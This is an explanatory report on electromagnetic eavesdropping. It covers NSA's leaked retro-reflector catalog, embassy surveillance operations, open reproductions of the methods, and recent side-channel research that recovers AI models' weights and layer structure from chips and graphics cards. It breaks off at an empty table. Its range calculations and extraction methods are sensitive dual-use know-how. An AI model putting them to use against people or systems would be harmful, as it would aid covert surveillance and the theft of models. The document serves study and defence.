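| LOUDAUTO | Picks up speech | Hears office speech from over 20 feet | Processing in development | $30 |
| TAWDRYYARD | Marks a position | Found easily within 50 feet of the radar | Processing in development | $30 |
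| CTX4000 | Radar unit | 1 to 2 GHz, 45 MHz bandwidth, 2 W or up to 1 kW with amplifiers | Operational, due for replacement | Not given |
| PHOTOANGLO | Radar unit | 1 to 2 GHz and later 4 GHz, 450 MHz bandwidth, 2 W | In development | $40,000 (planned) |
| NIGHTWATCH | Rebuilds screen images | Averages up to 65,536 frames | Maintenance only | Not given |

NSA listed only one of the four planted devices, RAGEMASTER, as operational. It went into a VGA cable, the standard analog connection between computers and monitors at the time. NSA usually hid it in the ferrite, the lump near the end of many cables that reduces radio interference, so the cable would look normal.

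A VGA cable has separate wires for red, green and blue. The voltage on each wire rises and falls with the brightness of that color as the computer sends the picture, one line at a time. RAGEMASTER taps only the red wire, which gave the clearest picture in NSA's tests. One color is enough to read black text on a white background, because all three wires carry the same pattern. But the operator would not see pure red text on a white background, because red and white both contain the maximum amount of red.

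Unlike SURLYSPAWN, RAGEMASTER lets the video signal change the reflection directly, apparently without a square wave. The video already varies tens of millions of times a second, so its frequencies hardly overlap with those of the slowly changing reflections from people and furniture.

A VGA cable leaks some of this signal anyway, so a collector might manage without the device. A commenter on Schneier's *RAGEMASTER* (2014) explained that the device's reflection is stronger than that leakage, which gives the operator more range and helps him tell the target apart from other computers nearby. The same commenter noted that the catalog had no version for digital video cables, which were already replacing VGA. The voltage on those cables doesn't follow the brightness of the picture, so an operator would need a different way to recover the picture.

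RAGEMASTER, the monitor-cable implant, stored nothing, so the collector missed any document displayed while nobody was aiming a beam at the device. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elite team of NSA hackers said to 'get the ungettable'*, a news report on Der Spiegel's disclosures, inaccurately described monitor cables modified to "record" information.

SURLYSPAWN captured keystrokes from a computer keyboard, roughly as the Soviet implants had from the Selectric typewriter. It could have captured more, because a computer keyboard also sends a signal for the space bar, shift and backspace. It needed no software on the target computer, so no antivirus program could find it. According to Schneier's *SURLYSPAWN* (2014), which reproduces the catalog sheet, somebody had to touch the target system only once. The NSA planned a version for laptops.

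Like the Great Seal bug, LOUDAUTO picked up room sound, but it encoded the sound in the timing of pulses instead of the strength of the reflection. A person crossing the beam might weaken the reflection without changing the timing of the pulses. According to the sheet in Schneier's *LOUDAUTO* (2014), operators could recover the speech with a commercial portable spectrum analyzer.

TAWDRYYARD signaled only its own presence. It flickered at a fixed rate, and a line at that frequency on the operator's display meant the device was nearby. NSA used it mainly to locate and identify RAGEMASTER units. This would have helped a team outside an office building that knew somebody had swapped a cable but not which window to aim at. Schneier's *TAWDRYYARD* (2014) gives its range as 50 feet. According to the full sheet, NSA was considering versions that would send back GPS coordinates or an individual serial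 number.

Some other implants in the same catalog cost far more. NSA priced FIREWALK, a network socket with a hidden radio that relays a target's traffic, at $537,000 for 50 units, or $10,740 each. One FIREWALK cost as much as 358 retro-reflectors, but it could also send data into the target's network, which a retro-reflector cannot do. Most of the complexity of a radar-read system is in the radar unit and the processor, which the operator keeps outside and takes away afterward.

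The parts in LOUDAUTO and TAWDRYYARD were cheap, and NSA used only commercial ones so that anyone who found a device could not trace it to the agency.

### The radar units and their range

The CTX4000 was a portable radar unit that sent out a steady beam and received the reflection. NSA wrote in July 2008 that the unit could collect signals that would otherwise be very hard or impossible to get. Its built-in amplifier produced up to 2 watts, and external amplifiers could raise this to 1 kilowatt.

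Because the received power falls with the fourth power of distance, as it did for the Great Seal bug, the extra power extends the range by a factor of only

(1,000 / 2)^(1/4) = 500^(1/4) ≈ 4.7

NSA gives a range only for the beacon, 50 feet. If that figure assumes a 2-watt beam, a 1-kilowatt beam would increase the range to about 236 feet, with the same antennas and no extra walls in the way. A commenter on Schneier's page about the CTX4000 got nearly the same answer. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because a stronger beam would also leak more power into the receiver.

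The operator would also become easier to catch. At 4.7 times the distance, a beam with 500 times the power would still be about 22 times as strong when it reached the target. If we assume an antenna gain of 10, the beam would deliver about 150 milliwatts per square meter, three times the strongest reading from the original Moscow Signal.

Making the transmitting and receiving dishes both 4.7 times as wide would again make the range 4.7 times as long. The beam would be no stronger at the target than before, and so no easier to detect there, but dishes that size would be harder to carry and to hide from neighbors.

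NSA and GCHQ were jointly developing PHOTOANGLO to replace the CTX4000. It would weigh less than 10 pounds and fit in a slim briefcase. The CTX4000 sheet gives September 2008 as the start of the replacement. The PHOTOANGLO sheet, dated 16 days later, gives its entry into service as the first quarter of fiscal year 2009, which began in October 2008.

The main technical change was in bandwidth, the range of frequencies that the unit can recover at once. The CTX4000 handled up to 45 megahertz, and PHOTOANGLO was supposed to handle 450. NSA's only stated reason for replacing the older unit was its age, but some arithmetic on computer screens suggests another. A common office monitor of the time showed 1,280 by 1,024 pixels, 60 times a second. With the standard pauses between lines and frames, the computer sends the equivalent of 1,688 by 1,066 pixels per frame:

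1,688 × 1,066 × 60 ≈ 108 million pixels a second

The signal changes fastest when black and white pixels alternate. Two pixels then make one full cycle, so the highest frequency the receiver needs is

108 / 2 = 54 megahertz

The CTX4000 could not quite cover this, so the finest details, such as the thin strokes of small letters, would have blurred. A 1,024 by 768 screen at the same rate needs about 32.5 megahertz, which is within the unit's range. If NSA's 45 megahertz referred to the radio signal rather than the recovered video, the unit would have recovered video only up to 22.5 megahertz, because modulation spreads the picture over both sides of the beam's frequency.

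The planned 450 megahertz was several times what any common VGA screen required. NSA may have wanted room for faster signals, though it does not mention any.

### Turning the signal back into a picture

The radar unit's output is one long stream of brightness values. To make a picture from it, the operator has to know where each line and frame begins. A VGA cable carries this timing on separate wires, which RAGEMASTER does not tap.

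The operator used NIGHTWATCH, a portable PC in a shielded case, to recover the timing by finding the rates at which the signal repeated. On the 1,280 by 1,024 screen, lines repeat about 64,000 times a second and frames 60 times. NIGHTWATCH could analyze frequencies up to 150 kilohertz, a range that includes both rates. Once the operator had matched them, the picture stood still, and he could send frames over a network to analysts at NSA headquarters.

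NIGHTWATCH could also average up to 65,536 frames to reduce noise. Averaging 500 frames improves the signal-to-noise ratio as much as increasing the beam from 2 watts to 1 kilowatt. At 60 frames a second this takes about eight seconds, and nobody in the target's office receives a stronger beam. Averaging the maximum number would in theory extend the range over that for a single frame by a factor of

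65,536^(1/4) = 16

It would take about 18 minutes, though, and the screen would have to stay the same the whole time. A pixel lasts about 9 billionths of a second, so a clock running on its own would also have to stay within about one part in 100 billion to keep the pixels lined up for that long. NIGHTWATCH could instead lock its display to the target's line rate.

By July 2008, NSA was doing only maintenance on NIGHTWATCH and planned to replace it with VIEWPLATE. Little about VIEWPLATE is public beyond its name. The sheets for RAGEMASTER and PHOTOANGLO list it as another machine that could process the devices' signals but give no figures for it.

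### What the catalog can prove

The catalog is a list of products, and its sheets for the radar-read devices do not name any target, describe any intelligence collected, or give the number of devices NSA had made or planted. NPR (2013) reported that NSA would not answer Der Spiegel's specific questions about its hacking operations and said only that TAO was a "unique national asset" whose work supported foreign intelligence.

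A few phrases point to NSA having used these devices. The beacon's sheet refers to "deployed RAGEMASTER units", so NSA had probably planted some by April 2009 or was about to. The CTX4000 and NIGHTWATCH had reached or were nearing the end of their service lives, which suggests operators had used them for years.

The evidence is weaker for the other devices. In April 2009, NSA was still developing the signal processing for SURLYSPAWN, LOUDAUTO and TAWDRYYARD, and the catalog doesn't show that it finished. PHOTOANGLO's figures were only plans. A commenter on Schneier's *PHOTOANGLO* (2014), who said he was a scientist working with radar, accepted the principle but wanted to see a working demonstration because he had seen too many expensive military projects fail.

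The figures come from a unit describing its own products to colleagues it wanted to use them, and at least one of its claims looks wrong. NSA claims LOUDAUTO uses so little power that its battery's natural loss of charge limits its life more than the device does. A common lithium coin cell holds about 220 milliampere-hours and loses roughly 1 percent of that a year on its own, or 2.2 milliampere-hours. Drawing 15 microamperes, LOUDAUTO would use about 131 milliampere-hours a year, some 60 times as much, and drain the cell in about 20 months, which is still a long life for a bug.

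The CTX4000's sheet is the best lead to real operations because it lists the unit's primary uses as VAGRANT and DROPMIRE, cover names that NSA also used in documents about foreign embassies and missions. Schneier explains that VAGRANT meant collecting data from computer screens and DROPMIRE from printers.

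## NSA collection from embassies and missions in the documents published in 2013

An NSA list dated September 10, 2010, covers 50 close-access operations against foreign embassies, United Nations missions and similar offices in Washington and New York. In 15, the NSA read computer screens, sensed magnetic fields or picked up signals from a laser printer. In the other 35, it used implants, copied hard drives or tapped telephone switchboards. A slide from about 2007 seems to show text from an encrypted fax machine at the European Union's embassy in Washington.

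Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave both documents to journalists in 2013. Most of the targets in the published entries belonged to allied or neutral countries. Every site was in the United States, so the US was collecting from embassies and missions that it hosted.

### The sites on the list

The list came out in pieces. Jordans (2013), in *New NSA spying allegations rile European allies*, reports that Der Spiegel described documents on the EU offices at the end of June 2013 but had seen only part of them. Le Monde printed the French entries from NSA's *Close Access SIGADs* (2010) in October, and L'Espresso published the Italian ones in December. The fullest version, NSA's *Close Access SIGADS* (2010), was released on May 13, 2014, according to ACLU's *Close Access SIGADs* (2014).

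A SIGAD is a code for an intercept facility. NSA gave all its close-access collection inside the United States the code US-3136, then added two letters for each combination of site and method, so one embassy can have several entries. The code for overseas operations, US-3137, has no entries under it in the published version.

| Target | Site | Cover name | Screens and emanations | Other methods |
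|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Embassy | KATEEL | | HIGHLANDS, LIFESAVER |
| Brazil | UN mission | POCOMOKE | VAGRANT | HIGHLANDS, LIFESAVER |
| Bulgaria | Embassy | MERCED | | HIGHLANDS |
| Colombia | Trade bureau, New York | BANISTER | | LIFESAVER |
| EU | Embassy | MAGOTHY | DROPMIRE | HIGHLANDS, MINERALIZE |
| EU | UN mission | PERDIDO | | HIGHLANDS, LIFESAVER |
| France | Embassy | WABASH | | HIGHLANDS, PBX |
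| France | UN mission | BLACKFOOT | VAGRANT | HIGHLANDS |
| Georgia | Embassy | NAVARRO | VAGRANT | HIGHLANDS |
| Greece | Embassy | KLONDIKE | | HIGHLANDS, LIFESAVER, PBX |
| Greece | UN mission | POWELL | | HIGHLANDS, LIFESAVER |
| India | Embassy | OSAGE | VAGRANT | HIGHLANDS, LIFESAVER |
| India | Embassy annex | OSWAYO | VAGRANT | HIGHLANDS |
| India | UN mission | NASHUA | VAGRANT, MAGNETIC | HIGHLANDS, LIFESAVER |
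| Italy | Embassy | BRUNEAU, HEMLOCK | | HIGHLANDS, LIFESAVER |
| Japan | UN mission | MULBERRY | VAGRANT, MAGNETIC | HIGHLANDS, MINERALIZE |
| Mexico | UN mission | ALAMITO | | LIFESAVER |
| Slovakia | Embassy | FLEMING | VAGRANT | HIGHLANDS |
| South Africa | UN mission and consulate | DOBIE | VAGRANT | HIGHLANDS |
| South Korea | UN mission | SULPHUR | VAGRANT | |
| Taiwan | Representative office, New York | REQUETTE | VAGRANT | |
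| Venezuela | Embassy | YUKON | | LIFESAVER |
| Venezuela | UN mission | WESTPORT | | LIFESAVER |
| Vietnam | Embassy | PANTHER | | HIGHLANDS |
| Vietnam | UN mission | NAVAJO | VAGRANT | HIGHLANDS |

NSA put an asterisk beside targets it had dropped or expected to drop soon. Only Brazil, the EU, France and Greece have none.

### What the methods were

A glossary at the end of the list defines each method in a few words.

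| Method | NSA's definition, lightly shortened | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| VAGRANT | Collection of computer screens | 12 |
| MAGNETIC | Sensor collection of magnetic emanations | 2 |
| DROPMIRE | Passive collection of emanations using an antenna; laser printer collection, not implanted | 1 |
| OCEAN | Optical collection system for raster-based computer screens | 0 |
| HIGHLANDS | Collection from implants | 19 |
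| LIFESAVER | Imaging of the hard drive | 12 |
| MINERALIZE | Collection from an implant on a local network | 2 |
| PBX | Telephone switchboard | 2 |

The definition of VAGRANT leaves out how NSA obtained the picture. The agency's catalog lists VAGRANT as a main use of the CTX4000 radar unit, so at least some of these operations probably relied on retro-reflectors in monitor cables. In others, NSA may have received the radio signals that an unmodified screen gives off.

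MAGNETIC must have required a sensor very close to the equipment, because the magnetic field from a small source weakens with the cube of the distance. At ten meters it is only a thousandth as strong as at one meter, so somebody probably had to put the sensor inside the mission or against a shared wall. The Hindu's *NSA Planted Bugs at Indian Missions in D.C., U.N* (2013) describes MAGNETIC as the collection of "digital signals" and does not mention this limit.

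OCEAN applied to raster screens, which draw a picture line by line. A fast light sensor can record how such a screen's total brightness changes as each point lights up, and a computer can arrange those values into lines. The mention of raster screens suggests that OCEAN used this timing, since a person reading a screen through a telescope would not need to know how it drew its picture. The published entries include no use of OCEAN, so the list shows only that NSA had a name for the method.

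LIFESAVER meant copying a computer's hard drive. The glossary also defines CUSTOMS as "Customs opportunities (not LIFESAVER)". The exclusion suggests that NSA sometimes copied drives while equipment was passing through customs, so that nobody had to enter the embassy. BLACKHEART meant collection from an FBI implant. Neither CUSTOMS nor BLACKHEART appears in a published entry.

### The encrypted fax machine

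The Guardian published the DROPMIRE slide with its first report on the embassies. According to its caption, DROPMIRE was "implanted on the Cryptofax" at the EU embassy. The Snowden Archive's *DROPMIRE* dates the slide to January 6, 2007, and adds that the embassy used the machine to send cables to foreign ministries in European capitals. The scanner and printer in such a machine both handle plaintext.

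The slide includes a noisy image of some text. Kuhn recognized it from his own experiments and explained it the same day in *Eavesdropping a fax machine* (2013), a post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper. In a laser printer, a single beam crosses the page line after line and switches on or off wherever the image changes between black and white. Each time it switches, the cable that powers the laser emits a brief radio pulse. An eavesdropper who records these pulses and arranges them line by line gets a picture of only the page's vertical edges, because the beam does not switch as it runs along a horizontal edge. In the Guardian's image, the letters "EC NCN" have bright vertical strokes and almost no horizontal ones.

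Some arithmetic shows what the receiver needed. A letter-size page at 600 dots per inch has 5,100 by 6,600 pixels. At ten pages a minute, the printer draws

5,100 × 6,600 / 6 ≈ 5.6 million pixels a second

so the receiver needs a bandwidth of several megahertz. Unlike a screen, a printer normally draws a page once, so averaging cannot help the eavesdropper. Kuhn estimated that the signal from an unmodified machine would be hard to receive from more than a few meters or tens of meters away.

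The letters also lean backward, which happens when the eavesdropper's line rate is slightly wrong. If they lean by ten degrees, each line is out of place by about 0.18 pixels, and the timing error is roughly

0.18 / 5,100 ≈ 35 parts per million

Ordinary clock crystals can differ by this much. Kuhn said he would have expected NSA to correct it automatically.

His explanation leaves a difficulty, because a fax machine prints the pages it receives, while the slide's text concerns the cables the embassy sent. NSA could have read those from the printer only if the machine printed copies. Otherwise the signal would have had to come from the scanner, which also reads a page line by line.

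It is also unclear what NSA had "implanted". The Guardian took the slide to mean a bug inside the fax machine. Kuhn thought a purpose-built digital transmitter unlikely, because it would have produced a clean picture. He suggested that NSA might have made the machine leak more strongly without adding electronics, for example by disconnecting a ground wire so that the current returned through the metal case. The wire and the case would form a loop that acted as an antenna, and an inspector would find no extra circuit board. NSA might instead have hidden a relay nearby to record the weak signal and retransmit it, or aimed a microwave beam at the machine.

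The other NSA documents describe DROPMIRE inconsistently. The 2010 glossary defines it as passive and "NOT" implanted, but the 2008 catalog entry for the CTX4000, a radar unit, lists DROPMIRE as a use for the device. NSA may have used the name for any collection from printers and changed the technique over time. The list's only DROPMIRE entry is for the same EU embassy and has no asterisk, so NSA apparently still valued the operation more than three years after the date on the slide.

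Some news reports confused the EU's two American offices. An AFP report in SecurityWeek linked the fax machine to operation "Perdido", but on the list PERDIDO refers to the EU's mission to the UN and MAGOTHY to the embassy.

### Counting emanations against implants

If all the VAGRANT entries count as emanations, emanations account for 15 of the 50 entries (30 percent) and appear at 13 of the 25 sites. But under NSA's definitions, only the MAGNETIC and DROPMIRE entries certainly involved emanations. Implants account for 21 entries by definition, and for 33 if every VAGRANT operation used a planted reflector. An operation can belong to both groups because a planted reflector is also an implant.

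Ten of the 12 VAGRANT sites also had a HIGHLANDS implant, but so did 9 of the 13 sites without VAGRANT. The overlap is only slightly larger than one would expect if the two methods were unrelated, so it is weak evidence that the same people installed both.

NSA used asterisks to mark whole targets that it had dropped or planned to drop, and every entry for a country has the same status. The asterisks cover 12 of the 15 emanation entries and 19 of the other 35, but this difference doesn't necessarily mean that NSA was retreating from emanations. It may have lost interest in India or Japan without being dissatisfied with VAGRANT.

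The published list is also incomplete. A Reuters report that Derechos reposted quotes the Guardian as saying that the targets included "traditional ideological adversaries", Middle Eastern countries and Turkey, but the published entries include neither Turkey nor any Middle Eastern country. L'Espresso's copy of the NSA's list has a New York entry, labeled "COOP", that is missing from the fuller version.

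Early reports gave the total as 38 targets. If these were 38 separate missions, as the Indian government understood, and they include the 25 known sites, 13 sites are missing. The share of sites with an emanation method could then be from 34 percent (13 of 38) to 68 percent (26 of 38). The missing sites may well differ from the others, because NSA might have needed other methods against adversaries who guarded their networks more carefully.

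The number of entries also does not measure how much NSA collected, since one copied hard drive and years of recorded screens would each count as one entry. The list gives no start dates, volumes of material, or examples of what the agency learned.

### Official responses and the search for devices

The US government neither confirmed nor denied the operations. A spokesman for the Director of National Intelligence told The Hindu that the United States gathers intelligence "of the type gathered by all nations" and would respond to its partners through diplomatic channels. He did not answer when the newspaper asked why it should not print the document. Secretary of State John Kerry said such activity was "not unusual for lots of nations", the German broadcaster DW reported. In October, the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, said Le Monde's reports contained inaccurate and misleading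 information, according to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Clapper Says French Reports On Spying Inaccurate* (2013). He may not have meant the embassy list, because Le Monde had also just reported that NSA had tapped millions of French telephone calls.

European officials had little evidence of their own. Vytautas Leškevičius, speaking for the EU's member governments, told the European Parliament on July 3 that they did not yet have the facts. The European Commission ordered a security sweep of all EU offices worldwide, though its spokeswoman said they were already "regularly swept" for bugs (NDTV, *European Union orders security sweep after US spy claims*). The Commission does not appear to have published the results. Ziobro, a member of the European Parliament, later submitted a written question, *Surveillance of EU political leaders* (2013), asking the Commission for its assessment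 of the spying.

An EU spokesman played down the reports because both of the EU's offices in the United States had moved since the period the reports described. Agence Europe's *Bugging by NSA sows trouble in trans-Atlantic relations* quotes him as saying that the EU had "a completely new security system". Two months later, Der Spiegel reported that NSA had continued to spy on the EU's New York mission after the mission moved in autumn 2012. According to The Irish Times' *US spy agency bugged UN headquarters, Der Spiegel reports*, Snowden's files included plans of the mission and its computer systems.

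The best evidence that any of the EU operations worked is an internal NSA presentation about computer networks. The embassy and the UN mission shared an encrypted link, and NSA technicians explained that if they lost access to one site, they could return through the other. They had done so "several times when we got locked out of Magothy", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Revealed Spying on the UN and EU Embassies*. This confirms access to the embassy's network, but not that DROPMIRE produced useful text. The noisy image on the slide is the only published sample of what DROPMIRE collected.

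India's response was similar to the EU's. One diplomat told The Hindu that the spying might have done "extensive damage" to India's positions at the UN, while the embassy insisted that its premises were safe. That December, the foreign minister, Salman Khurshid, told parliament in a written reply (Lok Sabha, *Espionage on Indian Missions*, 2013) that India had raised the matter with senior American officials and was still waiting for a substantive answer. He also said Indian agencies regularly audited the missions' computer and communications systems. None of the targets has publicly produced a device from any of the 25 sites.

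## What open research has reproduced, 1985 to 2026

In 1985, the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck reported reading a computer screen from about 50 meters away with an ordinary television set. Researchers outside government have since read a laptop screen through three walls, captured typing with a retro-reflector, and recovered weights from small AI computers with a probe beside the chip. From several meters away, they have recovered the structure of AI models but not their weights.

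### Van Eck's television set

Van Eck worked in the laboratories of PTT, the Dutch post and telephone company. His paper, *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units*, showed that a television, an antenna and about $15 worth of extra circuitry were enough to exploit the leaks from a display. The usual view had been that only professionals with very sophisticated equipment could do this, though a Swedish government committee had already warned businesses about leaking equipment in a 1984 booklet.

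The screens he tested drew their picture line by line, as a television does, and gave off signals that resembled a broadcast. The extra circuitry only kept the picture still. PTT's radio inspectors had already received several complaints from people who were accidentally picking up information from the screens of a nearby travel agency.

Van Eck got a clear picture at about 50 meters, or about 10 meters if the screen had a metal case. All the screens met the proposed limits on radio interference. He estimated that the maximum distances were about 1 kilometer and 200 meters, and these larger figures need more caution. Both are 20 times what he measured, which requires a gain of 26 dB under the inverse-square law. He expected at least 10 dB from a directional antenna and, at best, 3 dB from reflecting objects near the screen. Together these give

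50 × 10^(13/20) ≈ 220 meters

The other 13 dB presumably came from his finding that screens radiated most strongly between the television broadcast bands. But he noted that only future televisions would be able to tune to those frequencies, so an ordinary set of the time probably could not have picked up a screen's signal from a kilometer away.

His team also tried the method from a car parked outside an office building and photographed text from a word processor inside, which convinced the skeptics at PTT. In February 1985, he took a van with a 10-meter mast to London for a BBC television program. Many people watched the van in broad daylight, but nobody asked what it was doing there. He reported that he could read screens in buildings "from a large distance", but did not give the distance or disclose what he had read.

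Van Eck found that putting many terminals in one room gave little protection, because even two units of the same model radiated most strongly at different frequencies. Boak had reported the same about cipher machines.

### Kuhn's laptop and tube screens

Kuhn repeated the work on newer screens in the 2000s, using equipment he expected a well-funded professional eavesdropper to have. In his best-documented test, he read text from a Toshiba laptop 10 meters away, through two offices and three plasterboard walls. He did not use a directional antenna, and the building contained more than a hundred other computers.

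According to wall measurements that Kuhn collected, three double plasterboard walls reduce a signal by about 11 dB. He averaged 12 frames, which took only 160 milliseconds and improved the signal-to-noise ratio by almost the same amount, about 11 dB.

The laptop's signal came from the digital cable that runs through the hinge to the screen. Some flat screens were considerably easier to read than many older tube screens. A tube screen's signal showed only the vertical edges of letters, as in NSA's image from the fax machine. On the laptop, each color had its own brightness in the received picture because the computer sent a different pattern of bits for each color.

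Kuhn also read tube screens from their flickering light, in the closest open equivalent to NSA's OCEAN. The sensor does not need a view of the screen, because light reflected from a wall or the user's face can be enough. Kuhn had to remove the blur caused by the screen's afterglow. The method does not work on flat screens, which update a whole row of points at once.

### Why a repeated signal is easier to read

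Suppose each frame from a screen contributes a signal of size s, along with random noise of typical size σ. When an eavesdropper adds up N frames, the signals add to N × s, but the noise adds up to only about √N × σ. The ratio is therefore

(N × s) / (√N × σ) = √N × (s / σ)

Averaging N frames improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √N in amplitude, and therefore by N in power. In a Cambridge test of automatic character recognition, software read a sentence correctly from 256 averaged frames but misread "JUMPS" as "JUHPS" with 16.

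A signal such as a keystroke occurs only once, so an eavesdropper can't average repeated copies of it. He can filter the signal and use his knowledge of the language, but it has to be strong enough to read from a single reception. Kuhn cites Smulders, who showed that an eavesdropper could pick up data from shielded serial cables at a distance.

A server may use the same private cryptographic key for thousands of connections, so it repeats calculations with the key even though the messages change. In one test that Kuhn describes, researchers used an antenna 5 meters away to recover secret values from an encryption module inside a server. AI models also reuse the same weights every time they run.

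### Retro-reflectors outside the NSA

After Der Spiegel published the NSA's catalog, a group of hackers started the NSA Playset, a project to build open versions of the tools in it. In 2014, Michael Ossmann, one of the project's leaders, presented his work on retro-reflectors at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo wrote in 2018 that his talk had largely inspired their research.

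The Japanese researchers Hoshino, Kinugawa and colleagues (2016) studied how distance, beam power and the speed of the target signal affect whether the method works. In a Japanese test on a PS/2 keyboard with a beam of about 6.3 milliwatts, the attack succeeded every time up to 1.4 meters and failed completely just beyond that.

This is a short range, but the beam was weak. Because range grows with the fourth root of power, a 2-watt beam like that of NSA's radar units would extend it to about

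1.4 × (2 / 0.0063)^(1/4) ≈ 5.9 meters

At NSA's maximum power of 1 kilowatt, the range would be about 28 meters. NSA gave a range of 50 feet (about 15 meters) for its beacon. A beacon is easier to detect than a keyboard because it flickers at one steady rate, and NSA may have had better antennas. The Japanese result is compatible with NSA's figure but does not confirm it.

In *A Feasibility Study of Radio-frequency Retroreflector Attack* (2018), Wakabayashi, Maruyama and colleagues captured typing from a USB keyboard, which sends data at 1.5 million bits a second, and concluded that the threat was realistic. Their result is the clearest open support for the keyboard device that NSA listed in its catalog and was still developing in 2009.

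Faster signals are harder to read because the receiver has to cover a wider band, which lets in more noise. If the data rate rises 100-fold and nothing else changes, the range falls by a factor of 100^(1/4), or about 3.2. *Reflecthernet*, a paper from May 2026, nevertheless describes a retro-reflector that captures traffic from an Ethernet cable carrying 100 million bits a second. This goes beyond the published NSA catalog, in which the implant for network traffic had its own radio transmitter.

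In 2019 Masahiro Kinugawa and Yuichi Hayashi, who had both worked on the 2018 study, joined Daisuke Fujimoto in research on implants that force an otherwise quiet device to leak. The idea resembles Kuhn's suggestion that NSA had altered the EU's fax machine to strengthen its emissions.

Hayashi and Fujimoto have since worked with Taiki Kitazawa and others on a method that may not need an implant. According to it4sec's blog post *Hacking the “unhackable” chips*, the researchers aimed radio waves at shielded hardware and studied the reflection, for example from its power adapter's cable. The blogger's own guess is that most shielded devices are vulnerable.

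### Recovering weights with a probe at the chip

An AI model's structure consists of its layers, their types and sizes, and the connections between them. Thousands of models can share one published structure and differ only in their weights, so someone who learns the structure still does not have the model.

In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered neural-network weights from two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers used in products such as cameras and drones. They removed the heatsinks and held a probe very close to components on the board. They already knew the model's structure and inputs, and assumed that an attacker would have an identical board to practice on.

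Their method used the fact that a chip's emissions vary with the number of bits that change inside it. For each possible value of a weight, they predicted this number for many known inputs, then checked which value's predictions best matched the recordings. On the older board, each weight had about 35,000 possible values to try.

The researchers recovered 9,564 parameters (weights and similar learned numbers) from two layers of an image-recognition model on one board, and 316 from one layer on the other. Recording on the older board took ten days. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, gives the total as about 15 million recordings, although the researchers gave an upper limit of 20 million.

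The calculation took six minutes per weight on the older board. The full model, EfficientNet-B0, has about 5.3 million parameters, so at this rate one graphics card would need

5,300,000 × 6 minutes ≈ 60 years

A thousand cards could do it in about three weeks if the method worked equally well on every layer. Horvath and colleagues said they lacked the means for a complete extraction, but that a well-funded company or state would have them. On the newer board, the deeper layers are harder because each measurement depends on four weights at once, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible combinations.

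*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, improved the method. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network on the newer board, this time while the chip used its Tensor Cores, the specialized circuits on which large models run. They typically needed 100,000 to 300,000 recordings per weight instead of millions, because they combined the signals from many calculations that used the same weight. They also chose the inputs so that only one unknown weight mattered at a time. They say this will not work on large language models, which convert words into fixed lists of numbers before the first calculation.

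### Recovering structure from the next room

ModelSpy, a system from researchers at Zhejiang University, the National University of Singapore and KAIST in South Korea, recovers an AI model's structure from a graphics card's radio emissions, without touching the card. The card reads and writes its memory in a different pattern for each type of layer in the model, and this pattern changes the strength of the emissions. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to identify the layers from these changes. The work won a Distinguished Paper Award at a leading security conference, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed*.

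Researchers tested five consumer graphics cards on 260 structures that were not in the network's training data. They normally placed the antenna a meter away, and the whole receiver fitted in a backpack. The system identified the correct layer for 97.6 percent of the moments in the recordings and was right about 94.0 percent of details such as layer sizes.

The first figure is less impressive than it sounds because it counts moments rather than layers, so missing a short layer hardly affects it. On average, the list of layers needed about one correction for every seven layers, or 14 percent. For one of the deepest models, with 101 layers, the rate was 20 percent.

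In a separate test on one card, the system identified the layer correctly at least 86.7 percent of the time at five meters, but only 42.3 percent at seven. Xiao and colleagues give its working range as six meters. A concrete wall reduced accuracy on the layer details only slightly, from 88.4 to 85.7 percent. Training the system on one generation of cards and testing it on another reduced its average accuracy in identifying layers to 70.5 percent, so it would help an attacker to know which card the target uses.

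The researchers then trained copies of four models from their recovered structures. The copies performed within about one percentage point of the originals, but this required the originals' training data. An attacker using the method avoids designing a model but must still do all the training. The researchers left models that run across several graphics cards, as the largest do, to future work.

NC State University reports that its researchers recovered the structure of an AI model running on a TPU, an AI chip designed by Google, by placing a probe on top of the chip.

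### Single weights from a meter away

*Kraken* also tried to recover a language model's weights from a distance. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, ran on a high-end consumer graphics card, with an antenna one meter away behind glass. The attack assumed that seven weights in a group of eight were already known and tried to find the eighth among 5,106 possible values. It used two million recordings.

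Horvath and colleagues published three examples. The correct value ranked first in one, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. Random guessing would on average put it halfway down the list, at around 2,550th place, so the card was probably leaking information about the weights. But they recovered only one of the three values outright and may have chosen their best examples. They call the leak "not yet practical" to exploit and say metal shielding would stop it at this distance.

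They also point out that an attacker may not need to steal every weight. Many developers adapt a public model by changing only a small set of its weights, so a thief could steal those and download the rest. This shortcut does not work against a laboratory that has kept its whole model secret.

### State claims that nobody has reproduced

Open research has confirmed the physical principles behind most of the operations, but often at shorter distances or on different equipment.

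| State claim | Closest open result above | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs read 75 percent of a cipher center's traffic from 80 feet | Secret values from an encryption module at 5 meters | Whole messages from a cipher machine across a street |
| The CIA read plaintext a quarter mile down a cipher machine's line | Data from shielded serial cables | Plaintext hidden in a line that carries ciphertext |
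| NSA could easily find its beacon from 50 feet | Keyboard at 1.4 meters with a weak beam | Measurements at NSA's power and distance |
| Gandy thought Soviet beams could read ordinary office equipment | Reflections from shielded hardware | The same result from outside a building |

Outsiders also cannot check how well government equipment resists these methods. The United States released parts of its TEMPEST test standard in 1999, but Kuhn reported that it withheld the emission limits, the test procedures and the definitions of some terms.

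## How far the public record can be trusted

The best evidence for an eavesdropping operation is the device itself. American inspectors recovered the Great Seal bug and the typewriter implants, so engineers could test them and correct witnesses' errors about details such as the Great Seal bug's frequency. Recovered hardware shows that somebody planted a device and how it worked, but not what the eavesdroppers learned.

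Declassified in-house histories give more background because they draw on secret files and interviews with people who took part, but the agency decides what gets published. Leaked documents date from around the time of the operations and were written for colleagues, not the public. They usually lack context. A catalog entry, for example, may not show whether anybody used the product. Memoirs are the weakest evidence, because people write them years later from memory and often have a grievance or a book to sell.

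The table grades the main cases by how confident a reader can be that events happened roughly as described.

| Case | Main evidence | Confidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
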